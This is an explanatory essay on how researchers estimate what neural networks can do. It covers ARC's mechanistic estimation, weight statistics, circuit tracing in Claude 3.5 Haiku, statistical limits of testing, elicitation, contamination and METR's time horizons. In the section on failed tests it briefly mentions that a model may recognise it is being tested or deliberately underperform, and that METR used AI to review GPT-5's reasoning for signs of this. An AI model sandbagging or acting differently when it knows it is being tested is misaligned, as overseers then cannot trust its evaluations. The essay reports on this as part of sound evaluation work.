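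Later layers are harder because relu outputs don't follow a bell curve and are related to one another. The algorithm therefore tracks summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the weights and the previous layer's cumulants. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network n units wide, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

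In networks with 256 units in each layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The results for rare events were more impressive. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the current program is often slower than sampling.)

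This does derive behaviour from weights, but a network with random weights has no abilities to derive. In a trained network, particular high-order relationships between units can matter a great deal, and the algorithm would drop them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. ARC expects the remaining step, keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, to be much harder. ARC also ran a public contest in 2026 to improve these estimates. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide, again with random weights.

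### The smallest trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how quickly trained networks become difficult. Its networks learned simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one discussed has ten weights and two units, and reads two numbers, x0 and x1, one after the other. ARC used what it learned to build a perfect version by hand, which works as follows:

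| After reading | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | relu(x0) | relu(−x0) |
| x1 | relu(x1 − x0) | relu(x0 − x1) |

At the end only one unit is positive, and which one depends on which number is smaller. The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but don't balance perfectly, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are nearly equal. ARC used the size of the imbalance to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. A tester would have needed tens of thousands of trials to learn the same thing.

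The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it worked on seriously has 432 weights (GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many) and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of this network's 16 units do. For example, one holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one. But ARC couldn't untangle the dense connections of most of the other units, and it couldn't use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling would.

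ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an algorithm with the right explanation of a network can always estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can with the same amount of computation. This is still mostly a hope for trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher in June 2026, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which it has to find structure and use it to improve an estimate.

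The same post gives a reason to doubt that the finished weights will always be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights that way, studying them would be no better than testing. Ordinary training probably doesn't scramble weights so thoroughly, but ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case, so it plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

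### Judging a network by its statistics

A much less laborious approach is to look for overall patterns in the weights without working out what they do. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) did this with 120,000 small image classifiers in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. They calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of the weights, and trained a program to predict a classifier's accuracy from these alone. The predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among classifiers not used to train the program. The program could also rank classifiers trained on a set of images that its own training hadn't covered.

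*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), by Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney, applies a similar idea to hundreds of published networks. For each weight matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In a matrix of random numbers, these eigenvalues stay within a narrow band. After training, a few become very large, and the number near size λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α). Among networks of similar design, those with a smaller α, and so more very large eigenvalues, tend to perform better. The method needs no training or test data. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) calls such patterns unusually strong indicators of quality. Researchers are still trying to explain why, for instance in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*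 (2026).

Both methods can predict a network's overall quality before anyone tests it, but they don't identify what it can do. If we swap the final weights for "cat" and "dog" in an accurate image classifier, it will call nearly every cat a dog and nearly every dog a cat. Yet the average and spread of the weights in each layer stay the same, and so do the eigenvalues of WᵀW, because swapping two rows of W leaves WᵀW unchanged.

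The ratings also depend on earlier tests. Unterthiner and colleagues had to measure the accuracy of thousands of networks before their program could learn which weights go with high accuracy. Forecasters similarly need scores from smaller models.

### Tracing circuits in a large model

Nobody can read a whole language model in the way that Nanda and colleagues read their adding network, so researchers trace what happens inside it on one prompt at a time. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known work of this kind, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku. They proceeded in four steps:

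1. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of Haiku that work on each position separately. It uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They ran Haiku on a prompt and recorded which features were active and where its attention went.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, and drew the largest contributions as a graph.
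4. They tested the graph by suppressing or replacing features in Haiku itself and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

In one example, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The experiment shows that Haiku identified the state as a step towards the answer and had not just memorised the sentence. But it was already clear that Haiku could answer such questions correctly.

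They also asked Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features approximated the sum, while another used the final 6 and 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together these gave 95. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three other language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. One of these circles repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. This resembles the rotation in the small adding network, and researchers knew what to look for because of that earlier result. They couldn't use it to predict whether a given language model could add, but they already knew that from testing.

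Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only part of what the model does. They also don't explain why attention goes where it does, because the method takes the attention pattern from the recorded run as given. In tests the team published alongside this work, replacing parts of the model with the second network that imitates them gave the same most likely next token as the original model only about half the time. It took a person several hours to follow the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

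This method therefore can't produce a list of a model's abilities from its weights alone. Someone has to choose a prompt and run the model on it, and the resulting graph describes only that run. Repeating this with similar prompts can show whether the same features appear, but it still covers only a sample of inputs.

Haiku chooses some of its rhymes before it starts writing a line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". People could tell from Haiku's poems that it could rhyme, but not that it chose some rhymes in advance. The researchers discovered this by examining the model's features, though only because they had chosen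 to study a rhyming couplet.

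## What can testing establish, and what does it miss?

The researchers who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some rhymes in advance knew to look because its poems already rhymed. People discovered most known abilities of large models in the same way, by giving a model a task and seeing it succeed. But a test covers particular outputs, and people use it to draw conclusions about outputs that nobody has seen. The reliability of those conclusions depends a good deal on whether the model passed or failed.

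### Successes and failures

To say that a model can do something is roughly to say that there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds. If a model proves a hard theorem and nobody gave it the proof, then it could prove that theorem with that prompt, those tools and that much time. A failure shows only that one set of conditions didn't work. The tester may have written a poor prompt or stopped the model too early, and no list of failed attempts covers all the others that someone might make. (Lucky guesses complicate this, since one right answer to a multiple-choice question shows very little.)

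Repeated failures can put an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of a large collection of inputs, the chance that it fails on all n inputs drawn at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 random trials without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate on that collection is below 0.3%.

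The same rule applies to mistakes. A thousand faultless runs are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day for a product that handles ten million daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million faultless runs, which is why ARC would like to estimate rare behaviour from the weights instead.

The rule assumes independent trials, and testers can easily break that assumption. Suppose someone runs a model 50 times on each of 20 randomly chosen programming problems, and the model can solve only 5% of such problems but solves those every time. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 problems is solvable, in which case all 1,000 runs would fail. As evidence about problems of this kind, the experiment has only 20 trials, so the bound is about 14%.

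The bound also covers only inputs like those tested, so it does not apply when a user adds solved examples to the prompt or an expert spends a week getting the model to work.

### What a model would do if it tried

A chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email may still be able to write one. Philosophers have traditionally handled such cases in people by saying that someone can swim if she would swim were she to try. Some have adapted this account to language models.

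They start from a simpler definition, which they think most developers already hold. A model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt format and a way of choosing output words, under which it reliably succeeds on many instances of the task. But this definition can count coincidental success as ability. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever anyone asks, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. A model that has memorised the answers to a test can similarly get them right without working them out.

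So they add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it succeeds reliably across instances whenever it "tries" to do the task. By "tries" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output was directed at doing the task, not that the model has intentions.

A tester can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". A model told to answer 57 fails the first check. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second, even if it happened to give 57 the first time. The tester discards the outputs that fail and scores the rest.

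A raw test score combines two effects, how likely a model is to attempt a task and how likely its attempt is to succeed. Safety training makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, but it may leave the success rate of its attempts unchanged. Solved examples in a prompt help partly by showing the model which task to attempt, whereas asking for intermediate steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. This distinction also implies that a fair comparison of two models gives each one the prompts that suit it best, since the same prompt may hold one back more than the other.

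Its proponents admit several difficulties. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so testers have few harmless changes to try. Testers also can't use outputs to distinguish two skills that would lead to the same behaviour in every case. An older objection is that someone might be unable to try something they would succeed at if they tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who would succeed in picking up a red sweet if he tried, but has such a morbid fear of red sweets that he can't bring himself to try. Suppose that safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. We would want to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that some suitable action also be practically available to the model, which one could measure by the probability it gives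 to the relevant outputs.

A low score can also mean that a model didn't attempt questions it could have answered. Suppose a model attempts only the 20 easiest of 100 questions and gets 18 right. Its score is 90% on the questions it attempted and 18% on the whole test. Which figure is the better guide depends on how the model would do on the other 80 if someone got it to attempt them, which the tester doesn't know. The distinction between not trying and not being able still seems worth keeping, because developers regularly find that a low score resulted from how they asked.

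### Abilities that nobody had brought out

In a classic example from 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems. The share that one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models got right rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the first score was far below the model's limit.

Current reasoning models write out steps without being asked, so that sentence does little for them, but other kinds of help still matter. In 2025 OpenAI reported how its o3 and o4-mini models scored on that year's AIME mathematics contest with and without a tool for running Python code. The same year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They then made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

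| Model | Help added | AIME score before | AIME score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Python | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | Python | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Finetuning on 1,000 examples | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, finetuned | Longer reasoning | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Muennighoff and colleagues used the 30 problems of the 2024 contest, so the gain in the last row is two problems and could be luck. The seven-problem gain from finetuning is harder to interpret than a gain from prompting, because finetuning changes the weights and so in a sense makes a new model. But a thousand examples are very few compared with what Qwen2.5 had already been trained on, so it probably had most of the mathematical skill before finetuning.

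The software that runs a test can affect the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two systems for giving models tools and instructions. On the same set of tasks, the task length at which o3 succeeded half the time was 94 minutes with the older system and 78 minutes with the newer one. GPT-4o also did significantly better with the older system, but the three Claude models tested showed no significant difference.

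A report that a model failed is worth more if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, and worth little if it doesn't describe how they tried. A model may also recognise that it is being tested or do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this.

### Memorised answers

Scores can also be too high because the online text that developers use to train models contains some test questions with their answers, a problem called contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can work out half of the rest, it scores 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%, but it would score 50% on new questions. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

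Researchers can check for memorisation by writing new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The leading companies' models did about equally well on both, so memorisation explained little of their GSM8K scores.

Errors in a test can also help detect whether a model has already seen the answers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions on the exam benchmark MMLU contain mistakes, so a model that scores much more than 93% has probably seen the answers.

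### Right once or right every time

A benchmark that gives a model one try at each question can hide how inconsistent the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and in another it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

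The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, and all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They evidently had the abilities but did not apply them every time. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the consistency score and the at-least-once score was 80 points.

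Small failure rates also compound, as they did in the ten-step problems. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each step right, it will get a hundred steps in a row right only about 5% of the time.

These figures don't measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. Models did worst on image questions, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less on these than on text questions. Someone who had seen how much it improves mathematics scores might have expected it to help with images too.

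### Measuring ability in hours

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave models the same tasks, and worked out the human completion time at which each model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. This lets testers compare models too far apart in ability for a single exam, which would be either so hard that the weak model failed everything or so easy that the strong one passed everything.

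By this measure, progress has been very fast. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The estimates for the strongest models are rough, though. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it fails, and long tasks are scarce. At the start of 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that February, METR first put its horizon at about 14 and a half hours. In early March it revised this to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker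 told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate to 8 hours or 20. More long tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so having one person attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

Noise of this size makes it hard to tell whether a forecast is on track. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra had decided that this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

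Even a precise time horizon would need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

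The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. In one variation, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on it. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

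Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than noise. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark might take a large improvement or a trivial one. This is a good reason to distrust claims about the shape of the progress curve. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a model can do a particular job, since they can test it on that job.

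### Work that is hard to score

Testing models on real work is easiest when a computer can check the result, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Developers can use the same automatic checks to reward models in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore warns that the recent speed-up it measured, which is concentrated in those two fields, may not extend to work that is harder to check.

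METR has begun to test models on hard-to-score tasks by having people judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests. They report improvement on the hard-to-score tasks too.

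Human judgement is slow and expensive, and judges disagree. It also gets harder to apply as models match or exceed the abilities of the people judging them. Evaluators already supplement their tests with other evidence. When METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on checkable tasks, it relied mainly on one machine-learning task and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic's staff had used the model in their own work and seen it do things that no outside test covered, but evaluators who use this evidence depend on the company to be candid.

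### What testers have to assume

Testing needs some theory, because nobody can plan a test or use its result without assuming some regularities. These assumptions first matter when choosing the tasks. For the toy network with a hundred inputs, 101 trials were enough only because the algebra had shown which inputs were alike.

Testers of language models usually group tasks that are similar for people, but a model can do well on some tasks in a group and badly on others. GPT-4 could usually decode messages shifted by one letter but almost never those shifted by two, so someone who had tested only one-letter shifts would have concluded that it could decode shift ciphers in general. McCoy and colleagues tested both because they had a theory about which shifts would be harder.

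A second assumption is that benchmark results carry over to real work. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and well defined, while workplace tasks are often tied up with other tasks and other people, and their goals may change along the way. Performance on the two could differ greatly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from differences in how each company chose and timed its tasks, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Still, nobody could have worked out the size of the gap without measuring the work itself.

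The third assumption is that results carry over to the next model. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a developer can test one copy and release a million. A new model has different weights, so it is more like a new chemical compound than another sample of the same one. Testers can expect it to resemble its predecessor only if some trend or mechanism links the two. Otherwise they have to start again. They usually do, though they still use the old results to decide which tests are worth running.

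### Searching for unknown abilities

All of this supposes that someone has thought of the ability to be tested. Since people can't think of everything, researchers have tried to get models to do the searching. In *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune had one model, which they called the scientist, explore the abilities of another. The procedure is a loop:

1. The scientist sees a record of earlier tasks and proposes a new one, with instructions for scoring it.
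2. A filter discards the proposal if it is too similar to a task already on record.
3. The other model attempts the task several times, and an automatic judge scores the attempts.
4. The result goes into the record, and the loop starts again.

This produced thousands of tasks, which the researchers sorted into dozens of broader areas of strength and weakness. People who checked a sample of the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

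The method can test for far more abilities than a human team can, but it has the weaknesses of its parts. The scientist model can propose only tasks that it is able to generate, and METR's staff were unimpressed by the evaluations that much newer models designed. The judge must be able to recognise success, which is hardest for abilities beyond its own. As in any other test, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the loop does little to help the model being tested succeed.

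Millions of ordinary users trying a model on their own problems will also come across things that its developers never considered, though only after its release. Kelly and colleagues, for example, began their benchmark by collecting posts from X and Reddit in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes.

Testers can estimate how much a search has left to find. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited its main idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next trial reveals something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials so far. If 5,000 random tasks have revealed a hundred abilities that each appeared only once, about 2% of further tasks should reveal a new one. Like the rule of 3/n, this holds only for tasks from the same source. A search program that never proposes a task in cryptography provides no evidence of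 what a model can do there, however long it runs.
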